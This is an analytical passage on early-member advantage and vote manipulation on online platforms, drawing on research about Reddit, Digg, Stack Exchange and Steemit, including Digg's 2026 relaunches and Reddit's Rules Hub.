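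| | News site comments | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given an up-vote | 4,049 | 30,998 | 35,704 |
| Given a down-vote | 1,942 | 30,796 | 31,830 |
| Left alone | 95,290 | 31,225 | 28,952 |
| Effect of the up-vote on the average final score | +25% | +11% | no clear change |
| Effect of the down-vote on the average final score | no clear change | −5% | −37% |

According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, the Reddit posts given one early up-vote averaged a little over 32 points, so the untouched ones averaged about 29. The early up-vote therefore led to about three more points from other people.

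Few posts gained nearly that much, because more than half finished with 2 points or fewer. Most of the difference came from the minority that scored highly. Posts with the extra up-vote were 7.9% more likely to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000, but these estimates are rough because so few posts score that high. A down-vote didn't reduce a post's chance of reaching such scores, but it made a comment 46.6% less likely to do so.

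### Why the results differ

The news site listed comments in chronological order, so an extra vote changed the number readers saw next to a comment but not the comment's position on the page. The effect must have come from the number itself. The number might have changed people's opinions or drawn in different voters, such as people who usually up-vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that it drew in different voters. The same kinds of users voted, but a larger share of their votes were up-votes.

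On Reddit, a vote also moves a post up or down the page. Glenski and Weninger think this explains most of the gain for posts, because higher posts get more readers and most Reddit votes are up-votes.

Placement may also explain why down-votes did so much damage to Reddit comments. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments on a post by default, so in a busy discussion a single down-vote could push a new comment out of sight, leaving few readers to correct its score. On the news site, comments stayed visible after a random down-vote, so readers could correct the score. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't record where each comment stood on the page.

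The effects also varied by subject. On the news site, up-votes led to more up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Among 500 of Reddit's largest communities, 22% showed a clear effect from up-votes and a similar share did from down-votes. Many of the others probably contributed too few posts for the researchers to detect an effect of this size.

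A site could reduce the influence of scores by hiding them while people vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* cites an experiment by Wu and Huberman in which opinions followed regular patterns when people couldn't see earlier ratings, but became either neutral or polarised when they could. But hiding scores doesn't remove the influence of a post's position on the page. In another experiment the paper cites, Lerman and Hogg found that a random order produced the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of uninteresting material. Sorting by popularity gave very inconsistent results, because small early differences grew.

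### Early votes without lasting power

These experiments are strong evidence that early votes give an advantage, because the researchers assigned the votes at random. On Reddit, a vote that officially counted for 1 point raised a post's final score by about 4 points on average, including the points it drew from other users.

Glenski and Weninger were surprised to find that a vote cast an hour after a post appeared affected the post's average score about as much as one cast immediately. A possible reason is that the value of an up-vote in Reddit's formula depends on how many votes the post already has, not on the post's age. Most posts never get beyond 2 points, so a vote after an hour was often still one of the first. For posts, being early seems to mean voting before many other people have, even if the post has been up for a while. Timing mattered more for comments, where an up-vote after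 an hour had no detectable effect.

Neither experiment shows that any member gained lasting power. The researchers' accounts voted for strangers' posts chosen at random, and their votes counted the same as everyone else's. On Reddit, a program's 30,998 up-votes drew roughly 100,000 extra points from other users, but its last vote had no more weight than its first, and it stopped influencing new posts when it stopped voting. Under a system that weights votes by reputation, a person with the same habits might also have gained heavier votes, if their activity earned them points. The experiments didn't test this, or whether a heavier early vote would have had a larger effect.

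People can deliberately exploit the advantage of early votes. Glenski and Weninger describe "vote nudging", in which someone asks a few friends to up-vote a new post and then leaves it to gain votes from other users. A post with three or four up-votes can also survive a down-vote that would have buried it at the start. People can also down-vote competing posts, such as other reports of the same baseball game. A member with a regular group of friends could do this for years without any formal advantage, and something similar seems to have happened on Digg.

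### The hundred people behind Digg's front page

Digg, founded in 2004, let members submit links and vote for them, which it called "digging". New stories went into a queue, and those that gathered votes quickly enough moved to the front page, where several million people a day might see them. Members could also follow one another and see which stories their friends had submitted or voted for.

Zhu (2009), in *Measurement and Analysis of an Online Content Voting Network*, analysed the votes of 580,228 connected Digg members, who cast about 91% of all votes on the site. In the month from 17 March to 16 April 2009, members submitted 257,536 stories, of which 4,571 reached the front page. About 78% of the connected members didn't vote that month.

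Zhu ranked members by how many front-page stories they had voted for before those stories were promoted. Each of the top 100 had voted early for between 14.4% and 34.6% of these stories, so the average front-page story had at least 14 votes from this group before its promotion. No story reached the front page with fewer than 15 votes. Most presumably had more than that, so the top 100 didn't necessarily supply the majority, but they were a tiny fraction of the roughly 130,000 members in the network who voted that month.

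They achieved this partly by voting often. Between 24% and 45% of their votes on stories still in the queue went to stories that later reached the front page. Given the figures above, each of them must have cast at least 1,460 votes on queued stories in the month, or about 47 a day. But activity alone doesn't explain their record, because some other members voted as often and had very little success.

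Zhu attributes the group's power mainly to visibility. Zhu scored everyone in the network with PageRank, a formula that gives high scores to people followed by other high scorers. By this measure, 76 of the top 100 voters were in the top 0.1%. When one of them voted for a story, many followers could see it. But Zhu also found that most members' votes had little in common with their friends' votes, and concluded that the list of friends' activity had little influence on most people.

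These two findings are compatible because a story needed so few votes that it could reach the front page even if almost all of a user's followers ignored that user's votes. Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, had 34,217 followers. If one in a thousand of them had copied his vote for a story, it would have gained 34 votes, more than twice the lowest total that reached the front page.

Stories that reached the front page also did so quickly, about 88% within a day of submission and all within three days. Once there, a story received more than five times as many votes as it had in an equally long period beforehand. Stories still in the queue after three days had lost about 95% of their activity. A small group that checked the queue constantly was therefore voting when votes had the most effect.

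It is harder to say whether this was capture. The group had a large influence on the ranking, and that influence could plausibly have reinforced itself, since frequent voting attracted followers and followers made each vote more effective. Zhu couldn't tell which came first. Long-standing members had also had more time to collect followers, which would be an early-member advantage, but the study doesn't measure how much of the top members' position came from joining early. It also doesn't compare the front page with what other members wanted or with an independent test of quality. Some of the hundred may just have been good at spotting stories that would have succeeded anyway.

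Digg had already tried a mild remedy in February 2007, when it decided to drop its public list of top users. Willison (2007), in *2nd February 2007*, took the change as a sign of how much such a simple feature can affect behaviour on a site. Two years later, a small group was still prominent in Zhu's data.

Digg is also an imperfect example of plain voting. It kept its promotion formula secret, and Zhu only suspected that votes counted equally. About 20,000 stories, almost 8% of those that never reached the front page, had at least 15 votes, and one had 1,936. Some had collected their votes too slowly. Digg itself seems to have blocked others, including one that drew votes nearly ten times as fast as typical front-page stories but was still in the queue two months later.

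### Zhu's proposal to weight votes

Zhu proposed giving some votes more weight than others because of fraud, even though the top members already had a lot of influence. About 13% of votes came within five seconds of the same member's previous vote, too soon for anyone to have read the story. Some stories got many of their votes from accounts opened that same day, and a company called Subvert and Profit paid members to vote for advertisers' stories.

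The proposal was to weight each vote by the voter's PageRank score:

score of a story = w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m

where w_i is the PageRank score of the i-th voter. It works much like EigenTrust but uses links between followers instead of votes. An attacker can open a thousand accounts in a day, but persuading established members to follow them takes much longer. This was especially true on Digg, where only 39% of links were mutual, compared with 62% to 100% on other social networks at the time. Members evidently didn't follow people back as a matter of courtesy.

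Zhu applied these weights to votes that members had already cast. Under a plain count, some stories in the queue had more votes than any front-page story had needed. Under the weighted count, these stories no longer stood out, which suggests that many of their votes came from accounts that few people followed. But the test used Digg's front page as the standard, and a formula that favours well-connected members will tend to agree with it because the top hundred members, who were well connected, had helped to choose it.

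The weights would also have been extremely unequal. Rose, the founder, had the highest PageRank score, 0.011. PageRank scores normally add up to 1, so the average member's would have been 1/580,228. Under the proposal, Rose's vote would have counted for about 6,400 times as much as the average member's. By comparison, the strongest possible vote on LessWrong counts for 16 times as much as a newcomer's.

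Zhu recognised that top members could abuse such a system and suggested adjusting their scores for past behaviour. Good conduct would raise a score in small fixed steps, while repeated spam votes would cut it by a fraction. If each offence halved the score, for example, ten offences would reduce even Rose's vote to about six times the average. This would deter obvious fraud but wouldn't affect a member who honestly voted for friends' stories every day. The proposal is also symmetric in the sense of Cheng and Friedman's proof, so an attacker could in principle build a copy of the whole network.

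### Digg's two relaunches in 2026

Digg declined and changed hands several times before Rose and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, bought it back in 2025. They opened a public beta on 14 January 2026. iPhone in Canada's *Digg Makes a Comeback* (2026) describes an open ranking algorithm and public moderation logs that let members see why a post ranked where it did. To check that activity was genuine, the site also used zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.

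Despite these measures, Digg closed the beta in mid-March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "an unprecedented bot problem", according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*. Spammers had noticed that Google still treated links from Digg as a sign of importance, and they arrived within hours of the launch, according to the closing letter quoted in sdinfoserv's *Digg Relaunch Fails*. Mezzell said that a site built on votes can't work if nobody can trust them.

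Besides bots, the company had a second problem, which it described in a statement quoted by the Daily Dot: "We just haven't found the right product-market fit yet." The two problems probably made each other worse. If 500 real people vote on a story, 20 bots make little difference, but if only ten do, the same 20 bots decide the result. A site that struggles to attract members is therefore much easier to manipulate, and its closure is weaker evidence of how plain voting would work on a busy site.

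In May, Digg returned as a site that collects news about artificial intelligence. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the site follows 1,000 researchers, investors and media figures, whom it selected using connections on X. Rose argued that people who can pick out what matters have "never been more valuable" now that the internet is so noisy.

Basing the ranking on what selected people do elsewhere makes it much harder to attack. Someone who opens 10,000 accounts on Digg gains nothing. An attacker would have to get an account onto the list of selected people or influence somebody already on it. The selected people also know the field, so they may recognise an important result before most readers.

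In exchange, Digg gave up most of what voting was for. In effect, only 1,000 people now have a vote, a sharper division than any karma table creates. Readers can't join them by making good choices on Digg, because selection depends on standing on X. People build up connections on X over years, so Digg has probably imported some of the advantage held by X's early members. Many of those selected also have a financial interest in which AI stories spread. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, topped the list.

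The change also makes capture harder to detect. On the old Digg, a researcher could compare the votes of the top hundred users with everyone else's. A site that records only a selected group's choices has no comparable record of what other readers would have chosen. But Digg can change the list whenever it likes, so the group doesn't keep its power automatically.

### Reddit's karma thresholds

Reddit faces similar abuse but took nearly the opposite approach. Many of its communities require a minimum karma or account age to post. In August 2026, Reddit said it wanted to rely less on both requirements. According to Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026), the company's reason was that they also keep out many genuine newcomers, and it hopes to attract more daily users without letting in more spam.

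Reddit plans to rely more on its own systems for detecting abuse and on a tool called Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post fits the intent of a community's rules. Reddit's older moderation tool mostly looks for particular words and patterns. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that Reddit had tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities and planned a wider release later in the year. Moderators choose whether to use it, and whether it removes suspect posts or only flags them. *Reddit引入AI自动审核系统Rules Hub，传统"karma门槛"机制或将退出历史舞台* (钟, 2026) reports that the tool could eventually lower or abolish the karma requirements for new posters, and also mentions a commercial motive, since automated moderation costs less.

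Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that Reddit was also restricting access for people who don't log in.

A karma threshold delays newcomers, while vote weight that rises with karma continues to favor members with more karma even after everyone can take part. Suppose a site requires 500 karma to post, and one member has 50,000 while another has just reached 500. Both can post, and the first member's extra karma gives no further advantage. On LessWrong, the same two members would have strong votes worth 11 points and 5 points, and the newer one would need another 49,500 karma to draw level. Reddit votes already count equally once people are allowed to cast them. The August plan changes who can post, not how much votes count, so it isn't an example of a site abandoning weighted votes.

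Thresholds can still protect an established group, because newcomers need other people's up-votes to pass and existing members can hold them back with down-votes. In the Reddit experiment, one random down-vote cut a comment's average final score by 37%, and most comments received no votes at all. A newcomer with a few unlucky early comments could therefore take a long time to reach even a modest total. If members also tend to down-vote unfamiliar opinions, a threshold will filter people by opinion as well as by conduct.

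Account-age requirements avoid that problem because newcomers don't need anyone's approval. But they delay every honest newcomer, and an attacker can open a thousand accounts and wait a month.

Rules Hub evaluates what a person has written instead of how others rated their earlier posts, so a newcomer's good first post could be accepted. That would remove an advantage early members have, but it would also give more influence to the moderators who write the rules and the company that runs the model. Reading posts also doesn't reveal whether the votes on them are genuine. A bot can write an acceptable comment and then vote for whatever its owner wants, so Reddit would still need a separate defence against fake accounts that manipulate its rankings.

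### The missing comparison

Influence on Digg became highly concentrated without a formal rule that gave some members heavier votes. The record can't show whether such a rule would have made the concentration worse, because no site in it ran both systems side by side. Comparing Digg or Reddit with LessWrong doesn't settle this either, because the sites also differ in size, subject, moderation and period, and any of these could matter more than the weight rule.

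Digg's failed 2026 beta also leaves it unclear whether weighted votes would have helped. They might have reduced the bots' influence, but on a new site nobody has much of a record. At the public launch, the users with the most reputation would have been those who took part in the closed test. Digg would then have had to choose between giving most of the power to a few hundred or a few thousand early testers and giving new accounts enough weight for bots to exploit.

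A site like Reddit, with thousands of separate communities, could compare plain and weighted voting by assigning each community to one or the other at random and keeping members' reputations separate in each community. After a year or two, it could compare how much influence early members had and how well later members' posts did between the two groups. Independent judges who couldn't see the scores or the authors' names could then rate a sample of posts from both groups, to check which system ranked the better ones higher. Randomising single posts, as Muchnik and colleagues and Glenski and Weninger did, wouldn't be enough, because reputation carries over from one post to the next.

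## Stack Exchange records: does joining early earn more reputation?

All votes count the same on Stack Exchange, a network of over 100 question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, but members can still gain lasting power because their points unlock powers over other people's posts. Its public records go back to 2008, so researchers can look for an early-member advantage that isn't caused by heavier votes.

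### Points and privileges

According to Stack Exchange, a member earns 10 points for each up-vote on a post and 15 when the asker accepts their answer. Members can earn at most 200 points a day from votes and suggested edits. Stack Overflow exempts accepted answers and bounties from this limit. Bounties are points that one member offers another for a good answer.

Points unlock privileges. Vargo, Tag and colleagues (2023), in *Poverty Traps in Online Knowledge-Based Peer-Production Communities*, list 26 of them, including these:

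| Points | Privilege |
|---|---|
| 15 | Vote up |
| 50 | Comment on any post |
| 125 | Vote down |
| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen questions |
| 10,000 | Use moderator tools |
| 20,000 | Become a "trusted user" |

The first thresholds are low. New members start with 1 point, so two up-votes unlock up-voting. Reaching 20,000 points from up-votes alone takes about 2,000 up-votes and, because of the daily cap, at least 100 days. According to the help page *trusted user*, members who reach that level can vote to delete answers scoring −1 or lower, and questions scoring −3 or lower as soon as they are closed.

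Once members unlock voting, their votes all count the same, so early members can gain standing and a say in which posts stay on the site, but not heavier votes. This influence can matter more than a heavier vote would, because a closed question can't receive new answers, however many upvotes it gets.

In October 2025, Stack Overflow loosened its lowest thresholds by making "free votes" permanent for members who don't yet have the points to vote normally. These members can cast up to five a week. Stack Overflow introduced free votes because tens of thousands of people a month were trying to vote and couldn't. According to Stack Overflow, a free vote changes a post's score but gives its author no points. Newcomers can therefore help to rank answers, but only members past the usual thresholds can add to anyone's reputation, so fake accounts can't use free votes to raise one another's reputation.

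In 2026 the company also dropped the 20-point requirement for joining public chat rooms (Stack Overflow, 2026). Stack Overflow announced that it opened a trial of opinion-based questions to all users on 19 February. The site used to close such questions.

### Thirty-two communities

Vargo and colleagues studied 32 English-language Stack Exchange communities, each with more than 50,000 registered users, on subjects from statistics to cooking. From each community, they took about 20,000 to 48,000 questions that were at least a year old and had a positive score. In every community, older questions tended to have more up-votes. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means votes rise exactly in step with age, the correlation ranged from 0.09 on Stack Overflow to 0.29 on the vehicle repair site.

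These relationships are weak, so a question's age is a poor guide to how many votes it has. With so many questions, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant.

To exclude both spammers and the most active people, the researchers then looked only at members who had written 10 to 20 answers, all at least a year old, with a positive total score. Longer membership predicted a higher average answer score in 31 of the 32 communities, all except the site about role-playing games.

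The table shows some of the results. The third column converts the researchers' monthly estimates into the effect of five more years of membership. On Stack Overflow, for example, the average score rises by about 1.3% for each month of membership, which compounds to a factor of 2.2 over five years. The last column is a rough measure, between 0 and 1, of how much tenure accounts for the differences in scores.

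| Community | Correlation of question age with up-votes | Average answer score after five more years of membership | Explained by tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeX (typesetting) | 0.21 | 2.6 times | 0.38 |
| Statistics | 0.18 | 2.3 times | 0.32 |
| Vehicle repair | 0.29 | 2.5 times | 0.30 |
| Mathematics | 0.13 | 1.7 times | 0.21 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.09 | 2.2 times | 0.15 |
| Cooking | 0.23 | 1.2 times | 0.04 |
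| Travel | 0.15 | 1.3 times | 0.03 |
| Role-playing games | 0.12 | no clear change | 0.00 |

Tenure generally mattered more in stable technical and scientific subjects than in art and leisure.

### Why old answers keep earning

Vargo and colleagues suggest that people tend to ask the most useful questions first. Someone who has the same problem years later finds the old page, and any vote they cast goes to the people who wrote it. Stack Exchange also discourages duplicate questions, so newcomers rarely get to answer the same question again. According to *From Asking to Answering* (2020), newcomers to Stack Overflow have complained that the easy questions are gone and that many other members are quick to answer the rest.

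The advantage of joining early should depend on the kind of question. If someone asks where to find the instructions for submitting a conference paper, the first correct link fully answers the question. If they ask which programming language is best for data science, a tenth answer can still be useful. Software that changes often also creates new questions for latecomers to answer. By this reasoning, the opinion-based questions that Stack Overflow now allows should give latecomers a better chance to earn reputation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

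Early members can build a large lead because their old answers keep earning reputation, even when later questions are just as good. Suppose two members each write 100 answers a year, every answer gets one up-vote a year, and one member joined five years before the other. After ten years, the earlier member has 50,000 points and the later one has 12,500, a ratio of four to one. If each answer had received all its votes at once, the ratio would have been two to one. The head-start model also gave a ratio of four at the same stage for a weight rule with g = 0.5, although every vote here counts the same.

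If the earlier member stopped writing on the day the later one joined, the later member would still need about 12 years to overtake them. The daily cap of 200 points doesn't prevent this, because both members earn far less than that. When a veteran's old posts do reach the cap, it limits what the veteran can earn, but it also stops a newcomer from earning more than the veteran from votes.

The size of the lead matters less for privileges. In this example, each member reaches 20,000 points a little over six years after joining, and the last privilege unlocks at 25,000. Later members are at a disadvantage only if their answers attract fewer votes. If their answers attracted votes at half the rate, they would need almost nine years to reach 20,000.

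New members now have few chances to earn points. Programmers asked 1,304 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, or about 42 a day, compared with 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). Huxiu attributes the decline to AI tools and the site's strict moderation. The Stack Overflow members in Vargo and colleagues' sample had an average answer score of 2.6. At that score, a newcomer would need about 490 accepted answers to become a trusted user, which is equal to every question asked on the site over nearly 12 days. The remaining questions may also be harder. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026).

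### More time or better opportunities?

Older answers have had longer to collect votes, so the 32-community study doesn't prove that early members had better questions to answer. If answers gained votes at a constant rate, and members wrote them soon after joining, a ten-year member's answers would have twice the average score of a five-year member's. The Stack Overflow estimate is 2.2 times, so extra time could explain most of the difference. But answers probably gain votes more slowly as they age, and some long-standing members wrote their answers recently. Both would reduce the share that extra time explains.

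Vargo and colleagues didn't control for when members wrote their answers. They argue that this probably made the effect of tenure look smaller than it is, because some early members would have answered later, less valuable questions. That is plausible, but the argument doesn't separate the value of a question from how long its answers have been online.

How much tenure matters on a site is only weakly related to how far old questions lead in votes. If valuable early questions were the main cause, tenure should matter most where that lead is biggest. The cooking site has the second-highest correlation between question age and votes, but the third-lowest share explained by tenure. Stack Overflow has the lowest correlation, but is near the middle for tenure. Across all 32 sites, the rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.23, which could easily be due to chance.

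An extra vote earns a member 10 points whether it came from a better question or an extra year online, and both are advantages of joining early. But the right remedy depends on the cause. If early posts have more votes because they have been online longer, a site could count only the votes each post receives in its first year. If the early questions were better, newcomers would still be behind under that rule.

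The possibility that early members were more skilled is harder to dismiss. In *Mining Stack Exchange*, Posnett, Warburg and colleagues examined data up to May 2012 from Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators. Average answer scores generally fell between 2009 and 2011, but when the researchers split each person's time on the site in half, the two halves had almost identical scores.

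If lost opportunities had lowered everyone's scores, each person's later answers should have scored lower than their earlier ones. The Server Fault result fits better with later arrivals scoring lower from the start, either because they were less skilled or because established members answered the good questions first. However, the site was only about three years old, and the two halves of many people's answers were probably only weeks or months apart, so the test could easily have missed a slow decline.

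A stronger test would compare answers that old and new members posted in the same month, and count the votes each answer received in its first year. Every answer would then have the same amount of time to collect votes, and both groups would have similar questions to choose from. Comparing each person's first few answers would also show how skilled the members of each group were when they joined.

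### How similar members drift apart

Members who start out alike can end up with very different standing. UCLA Anderson Review's *Gaining Status in an Online Community* summarizes a study in which Smirnova, Reitzig and Sorenson (2022) followed 30,418 Stack Overflow users over nine years of posts. At first, users gained status mainly by asking questions, and their answers and comments added little. In the middle ranks, gaining more status depended on giving answers that others appreciated. Near the top, comments also raised their status.

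Judging a comment often requires reading the whole discussion and knowing the subject well. The researchers found that comments by the highest-status members attracted more responses, which raised their status further, and that having status became a major reason for gaining more. They also suggest that these members may hold others back by taking most of the attention. Capture requires status to reinforce itself in this way, but the evidence comes from site records, and the highest-status members may also write better comments. The summary doesn't include how much of the divergence in status depended on when people joined.

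An experiment supports one link in this loop. Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, gave a single anonymous up-vote to recent answers by a randomly chosen group of about half of 12,182 Stack Overflow users. Within three weeks, 30.5% of the recipients had written another answer, compared with 26.1% of the other users. The gap was still about four percentage points four months later, and the quality of the recipients' answers didn't fall. They also became more likely to vote on other people's posts.

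Because Jiang assigned the votes at random, differences in skill can't explain the result. A member whose first answer in 2009 quickly got a vote may therefore have kept contributing, while an equally able person who got none in 2020 gave up. But the effect was largest among people with little or moderate experience and reputation, so extra votes wouldn't mainly benefit veterans, and could help newcomers catch up if more went to them.

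Jiang also estimated what motivates people to contribute. In simulations, removing the desire for recognition cut the share of people willing to answer to 26% of its usual level, while removing privileges cut it only to 84%. A site could probably make privileges depend less on lifetime points without losing most of its contributors. However, a free vote adds nothing to a newcomer's reputation, so it might encourage them less than an ordinary vote would.

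On at least one site, less established members write most of the newer accepted answers. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, for people who write software for the Ethereum blockchain, members with 10,000 points or more wrote 48.5% of accepted answers in 2016 but only 9.0% in 2024, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The drop probably overstates the change. The site was new in 2016, so few people can have had 10,000 points then, and the 2016 figure must largely reflect points they earned later. Members who began answering in 2024 have had less time to reach that level.

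On the same site, about one in five questions from people with fewer than 100 points never gets an answer, compared with one in ten from people with at least 10,000. Answerers may favour familiar names, or experienced members may ask clearer questions. Among answered questions, those from the lowest- and highest-reputation groups are equally likely to get an answer within a day.

### Does reputation track expertise?

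Giving powers to members with high reputation makes most sense if reputation is a sign of expertise. Vargo and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that reputation predicts expertise fairly well in technical subjects, but a large total can also come from one lucky post. In *A Question (and an Answer) about Expertise in the Stack Overflow Universe* (2023), the IEEE Computer Society summarizes a study by Wang and colleagues of more than 93,000 high-reputation Stack Overflow users. About 12% owed their reputation to a single answer, and nearly 14% had earned more than half of their points by asking questions.

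A good question can help thousands of people, but asking it doesn't show that the person knows the answer or can judge whether someone else's post should be deleted. One question had nearly 28,000 up-votes. Someone who asks about a common problem early can collect points from it for years, even if someone else would soon have asked the same thing.

Reputation also depends on both skill and the number of posts. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) reports that among users with equal reputation, those who had earned it with fewer answers were more likely to have a new answer accepted, though this didn't hold for users with very high reputation. Posnett and colleagues found that people whose first five answers scored in the top 5% continued to score well. A site could therefore recognize good answerers before they accumulate a large total.

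Wang and colleagues recommend a measure similar to the h-index that academics use. A member would score 10 if ten of their posts had at least ten votes each, so one very popular answer would no longer be enough for a high score. This would reduce the advantage of joining early but not remove it. In the example of two members who write 100 answers a year, the earlier one would score 9 after ten years and the later one 4, because none of the later member's answers would have had time to collect more than a few votes.

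### Proposed remedies

Vargo and colleagues recommend sharing an old post's future points with people who improve it. At present, someone who suggests an edit gets 2 points if reviewers approve it, up to a lifetime total of 1,000. If an old answer attracts 100 up-votes a year, its author earns 1,000 points from them, while a newcomer who updates it for the latest version of the software gets 2 points once. If the newcomer received a quarter of the answer's future points, they would earn 250 a year and have a good reason to keep it correct.

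It is hard to decide what counts as an improvement. Members with 2,000 points can edit without approval, so they could change a few words in the site's most popular answers and claim a share of the reputation from each. The scheme would then reward established members twice. A site could limit shares to substantial edits that independent reviewers approve, but it would need enough reviewers, and the people with reviewing privileges are mostly established members too.

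The researchers also suggest "inflationary measures" to help newcomers catch up with older members. Making every up-vote worth 20 points wouldn't be enough, since old answers would also earn twice as much. A site would have to award more points only for votes on recent posts. It could also reduce the value of old votes. Stack Overflow did something like this in 2010, when it cut the reward for an up-vote on a question from 10 points to 5 and applied the change to past votes (*Important Reputation Rule Changes*, 2010). One argument for the cut, quoted in *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018), was that some people had built up a large reputation from a "tiny trickle of upvotes" on hundreds of questions. The site has since gone back to 10 points, so people with many old questions benefit again.

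Vargo and colleagues also propose a more relaxed policy on duplicate questions, which would give newcomers more to answer. Readers might then have to search several pages for the best solution, so the policy makes most sense where the old answers are out of date. Monthly and quarterly rankings already let newcomers compete over a shorter period, but old posts still earn points, so a veteran can finish near the top without contributing anything in that period. Counting only votes on new posts would fix this more directly than decay, which would also take points from newcomers.

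The rival network Codidact separates privileges from lifetime totals. In *Coming soon*, Codidact says it wants members to earn abilities through their record in related work, not because one answer "hit the Reddit jackpot". To vote and comment anywhere, a member needs at least about five well-received posts, and roughly 75% of all their posts must be well received, according to Codidact's *Participate Everywhere Ability*. A newcomer with five well-received posts out of six therefore qualifies, while a veteran with 600 out of 1,000 does not. Newcomers still need votes from other members, which are hard to get on a quiet site or in a specialised subject.

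Discourse, a widely used forum program, grants members some trust once they have done some reading (*If more users could vote, would they engage more?*, 2023). Newcomers therefore don't need anyone's approval, but the rule offers little protection against fake accounts because software can open pages as easily as a person can.

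## Steemit records: votes weighted by a holding that votes can enlarge

Steemit, a blogging site that opened in 2016, gives more weight to votes from members who hold more stake. Members can buy stake or earn it, and votes determine who earns more. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, members can't buy reputation, and earning more of it doesn't add weight to their votes. Steemit stores its posts, votes and payments in a public database, the Steem blockchain, so researchers can trace vote by vote how stake affects earnings and earnings add to stake.

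### From stake to votes and back to stake

Members who lock up the site's currency, STEEM, need thirteen weeks to withdraw it all. Each day the system creates new STEEM for a reward pool, and each post receives a share that depends on the total weight of its votes in the first seven days. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) puts the pool at about 53,800 STEEM a day in August 2018, or roughly $134,000 at that year's typical price. Voters shared up to 25% of each post's payout, and the author received the rest. Both could sell what they received or lock it up to give their later votes more weight.

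The payouts come from a central pool, so a vote costs the voter no money, as Thelwall, in *Can social news websites pay for content and curation?*, points out. What members do use up is a reserve called voting power, so Steemit combines weighted votes with spendable ones. In 2018 the rule was roughly

weight of a vote = stake × voting power × strength ÷ 50

Members choose the strength of each vote as a percentage. Voting power starts at 100%, and a full-strength vote uses about 2% of what remains. Power regrows by 20 percentage points a day, so a member who casts ten full votes in a day drops to about 82% and is back at 100% the next day. A member who casts 40 a day never fully recovers, so each vote counts for less, and their total influence is only about 9% greater than that of the member who casts ten. Constant voting therefore gains a member little, unlike on LessWrong, and influence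 depends mainly on stake.

The loop favours members who vote for themselves. Suppose the total stake is 1,000,000 units, the daily pool is 1,000 units and everyone uses all their voting power. A member with 10,000 units controls 1% of the pool, or 10 units a day, and can collect all of it by voting only for their own posts. A member with the same stake who votes only for other people's posts collects about 2.5 units a day as a voter. If both lock up everything they receive and the total stake stays about the same, the first has about 14,400 units after a year and the second about 11,000. The first member's votes then carry nearly a third more weight, regardless of the quality of the posts.

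### Paid to vote early

Steemit also paid people more for voting before others. In 2018, each voter's portion of the voters' 25% was

(√(B + v) − √B) ÷ √T × min(m ÷ 30, 1)

where v is the weight of the vote, B is the weight of the votes already on the post, T is the final total and m is the post's age in minutes. Suppose a post ends up with 100 units of weight from four equal votes, all cast after the first half hour.

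| Vote | Portion of the voters' share |
|---|---|
| First 25 units | 50% |
| Second 25 units | 21% |
| Third 25 units | 16% |
| Last 25 units | 13% |

On Steemit, the first voter earned almost four times as much as the last for a vote of the same weight. Early votes on Reddit have more effect on a post's score but earn the voter nothing. On Steemit, they also earned currency that could make the voter's later votes heavier, so the advantage of voting early could become lasting influence.

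Finally, the formula penalized votes cast in the first 30 minutes. Someone who voted after one minute kept a thirtieth of their portion, and the rest went to the author. But a member who waited risked somebody else voting first. In the example, voting first after 20 minutes earns a member 33% of the voters' share, while voting second at minute 30 earns 21%. Voting first at any time after about minute 12 earns more than voting second at minute 30.

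Li and Palanisamy added up the weight of the votes cast in each second after a post appeared and found two peaks. One came at 6 seconds and the other at 1,803 seconds, when the first batch of votes free of the penalty went through. Members with the smallest stakes paid little attention to timing, while those with larger stakes contributed more to both peaks.

The second peak shows that some voters, or their software, knew the rule precisely. The first is harder to explain, since a vote after 6 seconds kept only one three-hundredth of its normal portion. Li and Palanisamy suggest that these voters were still trying to get in early. Some may instead have been authors voting for their own posts, who lost nothing because the penalty went to the post's author, or members who had already been paid for their votes. Either way, six seconds is too short to read a blog post, so these votes contained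 little information about quality.

### Votes for sale and stake for rent

Large holders could sell their votes to authors, and both sides could profit. Suppose a holder's vote adds $10 to a post's payout. The author receives at least $7.50 of that, so an author who pays $6 for the vote gains at least $1.50, however bad the post is. The vote also moves the post up the page.

Li and Palanisamy looked for such deals in records of 539 million operations by 1.12 million users between March 2016 and August 2018. They treated a transfer of money as a suspected sale if its message contained only a link to the sender's own post and the recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication. About 2.9 million of the 18.2 million transfers (16%) met these criteria. One account made 113,068 such trades and earned almost $1 million.

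This is strong evidence of an organised market, although some of the payments may have been innocent. Many of the recipients had words such as "boost", "promote" or "upvote" in their account names. The 16% refers to transfers, not votes. Members cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so purchased votes were probably a small minority by number, though they may have made up a much larger share by weight.

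The vote sellers, many of them apparently bots, didn't need a large stake of their own because Steemit let members lend vote weight to one another. Someone with 100 units who lent out 50 and borrowed 30 voted with 80. Li and Palanisamy found that large holders lent stake to suspected bots in return for regular rent. The biggest lender, who they say was also behind the blockchain's leading operator, earned more than $1.5 million this way.

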